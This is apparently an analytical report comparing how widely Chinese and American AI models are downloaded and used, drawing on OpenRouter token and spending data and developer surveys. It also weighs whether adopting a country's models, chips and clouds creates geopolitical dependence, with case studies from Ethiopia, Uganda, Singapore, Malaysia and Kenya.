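RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m had t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in size class b at the same age. There are seven size classes and seven ages, from one week to one year. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at that age.

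Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. After 60 days it had 6.3 million downloads and a score of 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 6.5 million downloads after 60 days, but its score was 13.7. Large models usually get far fewer downloads, so the cutoff for its size class was only about 475,000, compared with 1.5 million for Qwen3.5-4B's class.

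| Model | Maker | Parameters in size class | Downloads after 60 days | RAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI, US | 100–250 billion | 6.5 million | 13.7 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Nvidia, US | 100–250 billion | 5.2 million | 11.0 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu, China | Over 250 billion | 6.6 million | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Alibaba, China | 10–50 billion | 12.7 million | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | Over 250 billion | 5.6 million | 7.7 |
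| Qwen3.5 122B | Alibaba, China | 100–250 billion | 3.2 million | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Alibaba, China | 1–5 billion | 6.3 million | 4.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (30B) | Nvidia, US | 10–50 billion | 3.0 million | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | Over 250 billion | 0.3 million | 0.5 |

American models look much stronger here than in the regional totals. Two of them have the highest scores after 60 days, and GPT-OSS 120B still scored 20.3 after 180 days. By late May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model in its class. Developers were evidently willing to choose an American open model when a good one was available in a size they wanted.

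American models are strong in only part of the range, though. Nvidia's smaller Nemotron did much worse than the Qwen model in its class, and GLM-5 scored higher after 30 days (20.2) than either of the leading American models. By March 2026, Nvidia, IBM, the Allen Institute for AI and other newer or smaller American publishers still had only about 56 million downloads between them, around 6 percent of Qwen's total.

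A model may also score high because the models it is compared with had few downloads. Mistral released several of the most downloaded models with 100 to 250 billion parameters in 2024, when developers downloaded far fewer models of any kind. Including these models makes the cutoff easier for a new model to beat. The comparison between GPT-OSS 120B, Nemotron Super and Qwen3.5 122B is more reliable because all three are recent and in the same size class. Within one size class, though, the score only gives the same ranking as downloads at the same age.

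Early scores can also miss later growth. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, which gave it a score of 0.6. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total in its class. Developers may have discovered it late, or automated systems may have started to fetch it. The metric uses the same download counts as the regional totals, so it cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

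### Makers, users and borrowed foundations

All the worldwide counts sort models by the maker's country, regardless of where users are. When a developer in Shanghai adapts Qwen, the 70 percent Chinese share of new derivatives rises, even though this is domestic use. Hugging Face's spring report observes that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, so the worldwide share probably overstates foreign uptake of Chinese models. Chinese developers' use of ModelScope reduces this overstatement by keeping some domestic use out of the data.

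Studies of a single foreign country avoid the problem. In Rockbridge's study of South Korea, 58 percent of the new models that developers built on foreign models were built on Chinese ones. That is still a clear lead, but the share is smaller than the worldwide 70 percent.

The AI Wire reports that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and August 2026 were based on Chinese models. In almost every month of the year, the largest new Chinese open model, with between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, was larger than anything from an American lab. Adapting a published model of that size costs much less than training one from scratch.

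These models make the national totals harder to interpret. If an American company adapts a Chinese model and publishes the result, its downloads count as American when grouped by publisher but Chinese when grouped by base model. Counting by publisher therefore overstates how much of the training behind America's large open models of 2026 was American. By that count, the United States could gain downloads even as its developers used more Chinese AI.

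Nvidia, an American company, can benefit even when developers build on Chinese models. According to Hugging Face, most open models work best on Nvidia's chips, regardless of which country the models come from. A developer who downloads the Chinese model Qwen for free may well buy or rent an Nvidia chip to run it. Nvidia and AMD, another American chip maker, also published more new open models in 2026 than anyone else, over 200 each, partly to show what their hardware can do.

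## How much AI work runs on each country's models?

Four measures come closer than download counts to showing how much work a model does, because download counts do not record use after the download. They are tokens processed, requests (calls to the model by people or programs), use in production (in products and systems people rely on), and revenue. Outsiders see only part of the data on each measure because whoever runs a model keeps the records.

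| Measure | Who can see it | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and requests on closed models | The developer and the cloud companies that resell its models | Totals that the developer chooses to announce |
| Tokens and requests on hosted open-weight models | The hosting company | Statistics from the few services that publish them |
| Tokens and requests on a user's own machines | The user | Almost nothing |
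| Use in production | The user | Answers to surveys |
| Revenue | The seller | Company accounts and outside estimates |

No public traffic count includes AI work done on users' own machines, which can be substantial. Stan reports that in 2026 Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 records of a break-in. A large global bank runs Alibaba's Qwen in-house, according to research by the Swiss bank UBS described in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

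### What passes through OpenRouter

The most widely quoted traffic figures come from OpenRouter, which gives developers a single connection to more than 400 models, so they can switch models without rewriting their software. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and OpenRouter keeps about 5 percent of what the customer spends. More than 10 million developers and companies use it, including Nvidia and Zoom.

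Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for the ten open models with the most tokens on OpenRouter. The Chinese share of those ten models' tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Open-weight models of every nationality accounted for only 31 percent of all OpenRouter tokens in the first week of December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), so Chinese open models probably had a little under a quarter of the total at the turn of the year. This estimate fits The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which reports that Chinese models averaged 11 percent of traffic in 2025 and had more than 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026.

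The Chinese share kept growing. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the top ten models by tokens were open-weight, and Chinese labs had built seven of those eight. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models handled more than 60 percent of the platform's traffic that month and American models about 30 percent, down from roughly 70 percent a year earlier.

Weekly figures in the Chinese press look even more lopsided. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of them and the three American models handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That gave Chinese models 85 percent of the top nine's tokens. The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, which the article does not sort by country, so the Chinese share of the whole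 platform could have been anything from 53 to 91 percent.

The growth rates in these weekly reports are unreliable for a similar reason. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports that Chinese models' token use grew by 51 percent in the week of 5 October, while OpenRouter's total grew by less than 4 percent. At that rate, Chinese models would have added 29 trillion tokens in a week when OpenRouter as a whole added only 6 trillion. More Chinese models probably entered the list of leaders that week, so their combined figure included tokens that earlier totals had left out.

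OpenRouter's records also show who uses the models, which download counts mostly cannot. Fortune reports that by mid-July, Chinese models handled 58 percent of the tokens that American firms sent through the platform. Price is the main attraction. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less to run. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions.

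### Why tokens and dollars give different leaders

Most tokens on OpenRouter now come from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. By OpenRouter's classification, agents accounted for 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. A task that takes 100 calls of 80,000 tokens each, for example, adds 8 million tokens to the count. Typically 99 percent of an agent's tokens are input, so the model would have written only about 80,000 of those. An average request from a person carries about 3,500 tokens. A country's token share can therefore jump because a fairly small number of automated users use its models.

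Counting requests reduces this distortion, because agents made only 21 percent of them. A Chinese lab still comes first by this measure. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

The order reverses when usage is measured by spending instead of tokens. Open-weight models accounted for 73 to 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, but closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. On average, customers paid eight to ten times as much per token for closed models.

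The ratio is almost the same on a gateway similar to OpenRouter run by Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications. In June 2026, open-weight models processed 29 percent of the gateway's tokens but received less than 4 percent of the spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). This implies that other models cost about ten times as much per token. In July, Vercel found that Anthropic alone received 65 percent of the spending for 30 percent of the tokens. The open-weight share of tokens passed half for the first time in August, reaching 56 percent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

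Neither tokens nor dollars measure work exactly. Token counts overstate how much work cheap models do, because customers who pay ten times as much for a token presumably expect more from it. Spending understates it. When Lindy moved to a cheaper model, for example, its spending fell even though it presumably had the same work to do. The largest category of spending on OpenRouter is writing software to a plan. Claude Opus 5.5 receives 22 percent of spending in this category and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro receives 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). If Kimi is the cheaper of the two, as Chinese open models usually are, the difference in work done is smaller than the difference in spending.

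The money customers spend on Chinese models may not reach China either. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model and charge for it, and the Chinese lab may get nothing. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many American start-ups use Chinese models through such hosts, which keep the users' data in the United States.

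Mozilla goes further and puts open models at roughly a third of all real-world AI use and 4 percent of the revenue. The revenue share is plausible given open models' lower prices. The usage share is much less certain because nobody can see all real-world use. It is close to the share on Vercel's gateway in June.

### Adding the closed services

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because the service is most useful to people who want to switch between models. Most companies and developers stick to one or two providers they know, according to Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026). OpenRouter's data also exclude use through the labs' own paid interfaces, cloud platforms, consumer apps and private machines, as Yicai Global points out. They therefore miss most use of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and probably nearly all AI use inside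 China.

In May 2026 OpenRouter was processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in the company, estimated that this was 15 to 30 percent of Google's volume and 20 to 40 percent of OpenAI's. OpenRouter has grown very fast since then, and in the last full week of November it processed 250 trillion tokens, or about 25 billion a minute. Google's paid interface for developers handled nearly 32 billion a minute in the third quarter, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

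OpenRouter is therefore no longer tiny compared with a single lab's developer business, though it remains a small part of the whole. Neither of those figures includes the chatbots most people use. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

A rough calculation shows how much the closed services change the national shares. It splits the 172 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed in the week of 5 October in the ratio of the Chinese and American totals that Chu reports. It then adds Google's developer traffic and OpenAI's volume, which is held at the May level implied by Menlo Ventures' estimate. The last row adds use inside China, which the country's National Data Administration put at more than 30 trillion tokens a day in June 2025.

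| Traffic included | Chinese models, trillion tokens a week | American models, trillion tokens a week | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 141 | 31 | 82% |
| And Google's developer interface | 141 | 351 | 29% |
| And OpenAI | 141 | 423–495 | 22–25% |
| And use inside China, at the 2025 level | 351 | 423–495 | 41–45% |

The large fall in the second row is the most reliable result, because it depends on only one extra number, which Google published. Chinese models would have a clear majority only if Google's developer traffic were several times smaller. The later rows are much less reliable. Menlo Ventures' estimate for OpenAI covers a wide range and was months old by October. The calculation leaves out Google's consumer products and any Anthropic traffic that doesn't pass through OpenRouter. It also counts some requests twice, because OpenRouter passes requests for Gemini on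 to Google.

China's official figure was more than a year old by October, and Chinese use has probably grown a lot since. Even a doubling would have given Chinese models slightly more than half of the tokens in the last row, so it is unclear which country's models process more tokens worldwide. But most of what the last row adds is domestic adoption. Outside China, most work on rented models probably still runs on American ones, despite the Chinese lead on OpenRouter.

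The American lead in revenue is much larger. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. At a 5 percent fee, that would mean customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through the platform. OpenRouter's own prices suggest a lower figure of roughly $1.7 billion a year, based on the week of 9 November, when agents paid $0.12 per million tokens, people paid $0.41, and usage totalled 182 trillion tokens.

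OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic announced $14 billion in February 2026. Both figures are old for such fast-growing companies, but even so, customers' total spending through OpenRouter is less than a tenth of the two combined. If the quarter of that spending that goes to open-weight models all reached Chinese labs, they would receive about 2 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. Chinese labs also earn money at home and from their own paid interfaces, so their total revenue must be higher, but OpenRouter's traffic is poor evidence that they have turned foreign users into comparable income.

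### From trying a model to relying on it

Traffic statistics cannot separate experiments from products with paying customers. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, 29 percent only open models and 21 percent only closed ones.

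More developers used open models than closed ones, but more ran closed models in production. Of the developers who used open models, 51 percent ran them in production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Multiplying each rate by the share of developers who used that kind of model shows that about 40 percent of all the developers had an open model in production and 45 percent had a closed one.

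Developers who used open models named these difficulties, according to Mozilla:

| Difficulty with open models | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
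| Fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Integration into existing systems | 18% |
| Insufficient documentation or learning resources | 17% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |

SlashData concludes that the problem with open models is running them, not their quality. The results by company size give this some support. Among professional developers, production rates for closed models rise from 54 percent in small businesses to 73 percent in large enterprises, while rates for open models stay between 53 and 57 percent. If money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises should have higher production rates for open models too.

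Two things weaken that conclusion. The developers had already chosen to use open models, so the group may exclude those who found them too weak. Large enterprises may also prefer a supplier that signs a contract, provides support and already has security certificates. Mozilla lists ready-made certificates among the advantages of closed models. Better hosting tools would only partly satisfy that preference.

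Evidence from Vercel's gateway also suggests that fewer customers use open-weight models in production than the token counts would indicate. In June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of the gateway's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Heavy use by a minority of customers could explain both numbers.

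The survey does not show which country's models the developers used. Open models are most popular in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89 percent in each, so some of their worldwide popularity comes from Chinese developers using Chinese models.

### Do downloads track use?

Lambert and Brand acknowledge the faults in download counts but argue that all the usage data they have correlate strongly with downloads. The two do move together at the country level. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and took a large lead in OpenRouter's open-model tokens the same summer. But this is weak evidence that downloads track usage, because almost any measure that was growing in China's favour over those months would show the same agreement.

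Downloads are a less reliable measure of use for individual companies, and are often misleading. The phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. By January, its share of the tokens on OpenRouter's top open models had risen from zero to 27.2 percent, with no comparable rise in Hugging Face downloads. Xiaomi stayed near the top of OpenRouter, which suggests the jump was not just a fad or the result of a free offer. A later MiMo model ranked first on the platform in July 2026, and another was third in the week of 5 October.

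Meta's Llama shows the opposite error. Its share of the same tokens peaked at 37.4 percent in January 2025 and fell to zero by August. Yet users and their software downloaded Llama models another 152 million times between September 2025 and the following March, raising the total from 324 million to 476 million. Llama's share may not have fallen all the way to zero, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten leading open models each month.

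Model size explains much of both cases. A popular Llama model with 8 billion parameters runs on an ordinary computer, so its users' work never reaches OpenRouter. MiMo is so large that most people have to rent it from a host. Size also separates Qwen and DeepSeek, the two largest Chinese families. By early 2026 Qwen had more than seven times as many downloads as DeepSeek, mostly of small models, but DeepSeek had 31.1 percent of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January, the largest share.

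Downloads therefore show reasonably well which country's open models developers prefer, but they are a poor measure of which company's models are used for the most work.

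## When does using a country's AI make others depend on it?

Heavy use of a model gives its maker little power over a customer who can easily leave. The start-up Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek to save money, and it could switch to a cheaper model just as quickly. Whether foreign use of its AI gives a country power depends on what those users would lose if the supply stopped.

### A test for dependence

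How much a user depends on a supplier comes down to what switching would cost, how long it would take, and whether the supplier can withdraw what it has already supplied. If a supplier cuts a user off without warning, the damage is roughly

cost of a cut-off = S + L × T

where S is the cost of switching, L is what the user loses each month without the technology, and T is the number of months until a substitute works. If the supplier can't withdraw what the user already has, the user keeps working during the move, and L × T is close to zero.

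The hospital in imaginary Belmark saves $20,000 a month by using AI to draft letters to patients. Moving to another model would cost $30,000 and take three months. If the hospital rents a closed model and loses access overnight, it loses $30,000 + 3 × $20,000 = $90,000. If it runs Corland's open-weight model on its own machines, Corland can't cut off its access, and the hospital needs to switch only when it wants a newer model.

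Now suppose the hospital runs the same open-weight model in a foreign company's cloud, alongside its patient records and appointment system. If the company cut it off, moving everything would take a year and cost $1 million, and the hospital would lose $500,000 a month in the meantime, for a total of $7 million. The hospital therefore depends heavily on a foreign supplier, even though nobody can take the model away.

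The test therefore has to cover each layer of the technology separately. These ratings are rough, since costs vary greatly between users.

| Layer | Cost and time of switching | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High; months or years to buy machines and adapt software | New chips, repairs and updates |
| Cloud | High for users with a lot of data and software there; months | The whole service, at once |
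| Closed model | Usually low; days to months | The whole service, at once |
| Open model weights | Usually low; weeks or months to repeat any adaptation | Nothing that users have downloaded |
| Developer tools | Moderate; months to rewrite software | Updates, and any tool that runs online |
| Trained staff | Moderate; months to retrain | Future courses, but not what people have learned |
| Next release | Low if a rival's new model is as good, high if not | The whole release, before it comes out |

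Users keep the chips and model weights they already have. But a developer can download another model in an afternoon, while a growing service keeps needing more advanced AI chips, which very few companies make.

A Kenyan company shows why the test has to specify the supplier. Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese open-weight model with about a million legal files to build JibuDocs, which turns paper court and legal records into a searchable database. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), this cost about $25,000, and Simons estimates that using Claude would have cost more than $1 million. "It's absolutely the difference between having a business and not having a business," Simons said. Simons depends on cheap open-weight models but much less on China, because a good enough open-weight model from another country would also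 work.

### How control of a hub becomes power

The test describes one customer and one supplier. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can gain power over many countries at once through networks that private companies built for their own reasons.

As a network grows, new members tend to join the service that already has the most members, because it is more useful to them, and a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Members then find it hard to switch to a better service, because everyone else would have to switch too. A government with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

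Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used information from SWIFT to find groups that funded terrorists. In 2012, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts. SWIFT is based near Brussels, so the United States needed European cooperation to use it as a chokepoint.

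A government can coerce others through a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the hub's owner. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could obtain information from the big internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out. They also exclude from their account goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. For example, a country that buys wheat can usually find another seller.

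Chips fit the account best. Nvidia dominates the market, and its programming software, CUDA, becomes more useful as more engineers write programs for it. The American government also has the institutions to restrict access, and has used them to limit chip exports to China since 2022. Cloud services have hubs too, because a few companies run most of the large ones. A government with authority over one of these companies may be able to demand records from it and order it to stop serving a customer.

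Closed models can be chokepoints as well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its strongest models, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. Such an order does less harm if another company sells an equally good model.

Open weights are more like wheat than like the messaging system that banks must share, because a hospital's model works just as well if no other hospital uses it. Companies in several countries also publish usable models. The nearest thing to a hub is Hugging Face, an American company. If the US government ordered it to remove Chinese models, downloading them would become less convenient, but existing copies would still work and developers could share them elsewhere.

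China has hubs of its own further up the supply chain. In 2025, it extended its export controls on rare earths (metals needed for many high-technology products) to some foreign goods that contain even traces of Chinese material. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell now describes a world in which other powers can use chokepoints against the United States.

### What happened with Huawei and ZTE

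People who expect Chinese AI to create dependence often point to telecom networks. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how China spent two decades making telecom equipment affordable for countries that otherwise could not have bought it. The Chinese state financed customers of Huawei, the country's largest telecom company. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the resulting prices.

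Ethiopia was an early customer of ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese rival of Huawei. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network. Western lenders wanted economic liberalisation in return for loans, but ZTE's offer had no such condition, so the government could keep control of its telecom sector. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

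In exchange, the Ethiopian government gave up bargaining power. It had awarded enormous contracts without competition and committed itself to more than a decade of repayments. It eventually split the network's expansion between ZTE and Huawei so that neither could dictate terms. The two companies might compete on price, but both were Chinese, so Beijing could still put pressure on them.

The United States has had trouble removing the same kind of equipment, despite being far richer. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. After six years, the work was still unfinished. By the test above, telecom equipment has a very high S and a very long T.

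American officials feared that Beijing would spy through Huawei's telecom equipment or shut it down in a war. There is no publicly confirmed case of Chinese state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, a hidden way into the equipment. Sharma argues that China's power came from other countries' dependence on the equipment. Huawei remains the world's largest vendor of telecom equipment and leads in declared standard-essential patents for 5G, which their owners say any compliant product must use. It also gained enough standing to propose a redesign of the internet's basic architecture at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telecom standards.

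This history is strong evidence that customers can become locked in, and weaker evidence that China gained political influence as a result. Ethiopia lost leverage over contracts, but Sharma gives no example of Beijing using the network to change an Ethiopian policy. Being able to propose a standard also doesn't mean that others will accept it. Huawei's patents came from its research as well as its sales, so they don't show the effect of wide use alone.

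### Does giving models away repeat the pattern?

Sharma argues that open-weight models now make countries dependent, as cheap equipment once did. A government adopts a free model to keep costs low and retain control. To run it, the government needs chips, a cloud or data centre, and engineers, which Chinese companies also offer. As the government builds up adapted models, software and trained staff around one Chinese model family, switching to another becomes more expensive. It also needs each new release from that family to stay current.

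Chinese companies are building products and services around their AI models. Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres) in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Alibaba uses its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business, and Zhipu offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad.

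The link between Chinese models and Chinese chips is newer. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in an unusual number format, which it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. If most of the world used models that ran best on Chinese chips, buyers might choose Chinese chips to run them.

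So far, countries that adopt Chinese models have little reason to buy Chinese chips as well. Sharma accepts that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and Hugging Face found that most open models work best on Nvidia's chips. A foreign government that adopts Qwen in 2026 is therefore quite likely to run it on American hardware. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) similarly notes that African firms that run a model in-house don't have to send data to an outside platform, but still depend on whoever supplies their chips and servers.

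Sharma also grants that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, because nobody can embargo files that users have already copied, and users can replace them without digging anything up. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models, while the removal of telecom equipment has taken more than six years, which gives some idea of the difference. The Pentagon probably had few DeepSeek models in important systems, though, so its deadline is a poor guide to how quickly a country could replace a model that its tax office depends on.

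Sharma considers dependence on Chinese models still "shallow", and sees a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter as only a customer. Sharma warns that dependence could deepen if users build up adapted models and trained engineers faster than they can move them to another system. American companies run training programmes too, so users could come to depend on the United States in the same way.

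The next release matters most to the argument because a Chinese lab can still withhold it. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its labs' most advanced models. If open models improve at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a country that could not get new models would fall 7 points behind in six months. That is more than the 5-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 in September 2026.

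But this threat works slowly, and only if no other supplier publishes a comparable model. Users can keep running their existing system while they look for one. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Beijing, because other countries would have reason to avoid Chinese models. This kind of power therefore depends partly on capability, since a leading lab can get more from the threat than a lab with many users but several equally good rivals.

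### Two developers who changed foundations

Uganda's Sunflower shows what switching involves. The non-profit Sunbird AI built it to understand Ugandan languages, and the government launched it in October 2025. *Sunflower* (2026) describes two versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, both built on Qwen 3. The developer, Ernest Mwebaze, had also tested American models and found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, cheaper, and easier to adapt.

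Sunbird later adapted Google's Gemma 4. It trained the model on African-language text, then on transcribed recordings, then on a mixture of translation and other tasks, and finally used automatic scores to reinforce good answers. The resulting model handles text and speech in 69 African languages, according to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*. Most of the material that was hard to obtain, such as text in languages that few people write, belongs to neither Google nor Alibaba, and Sunbird can reuse it with any base model. Sunbird has to repeat the training for each new base model, but Munga reports that the smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3.

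However, Sunbird also published a Qwen version, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, which covers 67 African languages, and warns users not to rely on the Gemma version in production because it is still a preview. Sunbird now has two suppliers, which protects it better than switching from one to the other would have. Xinhua's October 2026 account mentions only the choice of Qwen.

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the state-backed programme AI Singapore moved its SEA-LION models, which specialise in Southeast Asian languages, from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba had trained the base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens. The adaptation added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3 percent of that amount.

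Developers can change foundations so easily partly because they repeat only the last 0.3 percent of the training. For the same reason, they depend heavily on somebody publishing a foundation. If every large lab stopped publishing them, AI Singapore would have to find a way to do the other 99.7 percent.

AI Singapore builds its SEA-LION models on base models from several developers, so the headline about dropping Meta is too simple. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a SEA-LION v4 model built on Gemma 3, and AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection also includes one built on Apertus, a Swiss model. AI Singapore has stayed with Alibaba for some later work, including *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, but it has working alternatives. Sharma describes using a mix of base models as a deliberate hedge and suggests watching whether AI Singapore stops doing so.

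Help from suppliers may make switching look easier than it is. Alibaba's cloud business gave technical support for the Qwen version, and the team trained the Gemma version on Google's cloud, where it got up to 23 percent more training done in the same time. Both companies gain a prominent customer. In *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, Ho (2026) calls Singapore a proving ground for rival Chinese and American business models. A small hospital would be less likely to get such help.

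Sunbird and AI Singapore train models professionally. To switch models, a firm with a finished product would have to test every function again, retrain its staff, and perhaps get new approval from a regulator. The two cases are therefore good evidence that model developers can switch easily, but only indirect evidence about everyone who uses their models.

Some firms avoid the problem by using several models from the start. The Nigerian company Curacel, which processes insurance claims, uses Zhipu's GLM for routine jobs such as extracting data, and Western models for more complex or sensitive ones. If either supplier disappeared, Curacel would already have a working connection to another.

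### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

Malaysia's government seemed free to choose a Chinese model but not the chips to run it on. On 19 May 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would provide a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025). However, Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reports that Teo described the project at its launch as a cloud with eight Ascend chips, run by the Malaysian firm Skyvast.

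The week before Teo's speech, the US government had warned companies that using Ascend chips could break its export rules, though it later softened the wording. The day after the speech, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of it. Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The ministry then said that the government was not involved in the project and that Malaysia was committed to all applicable export control laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

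Malaysia had large American investments to lose. Domino Theory's *Malaysia's retraction of support for Huawei-powered sovereign AI project* lists planned investments of $6.2 billion by Amazon and $6.5 billion by the software company Oracle. Oracle's project alone could hold up to 131,000 Nvidia chips. The Huawei project would have had 24,000 chips, less than a fifth as many, even if each of its 3,000 units was a server with eight chips.

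The timing suggests that American pressure worked, and Sharma reads the episode that way. But the minister may also have been wrong. Lim (2025) reports in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* that Huawei told Fortune it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. The government may have been correcting an exaggerated speech about a private company's small project.

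Sacks also used the speech to justify repealing a Biden-era rule that limited many countries' access to American AI chips. On this view, a supplier that restricts its customers too much gives them a reason to buy from Huawei. A threat to cut off chips is powerful while the alternatives are poor, but carrying it out encourages customers and rivals to improve those alternatives.

### AI in government services and national clouds

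Governments change suppliers more slowly than start-ups because their systems are large, many people rely on them, and new contracts take time. Chinese suppliers have a head start in some African countries. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that a data centre in Konza, Kenya's planned technology city, provides computing services to the government. Huawei built the centre with Chinese loans. Kenya's mobile payment system, M-Pesa, also runs on Huawei technology.

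Neither example is mainly about AI models, but both could shape which models Kenya uses. Some Kenyan projects plan to use DeepSeek's technology against telecom fraud, and a government that already rents space in a Huawei-built data centre may find it easiest to run such systems there. Kenya could replace the model fairly easily, but replacing the data centre or the payment system would be more like the American removal of telecom equipment.

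China also supplies finished public services. In July 2026 its weather agency delivered an upgraded early-warning system, MAZU, to Djibouti. Xinhua reports that the system forecasts weather on a 3-kilometre grid instead of a 9-kilometre one and updates its three-day forecasts every six hours. China plans to extend it to 30 countries in five years. These countries will depend less on China if their own staff can run the system without Chinese data and updates.

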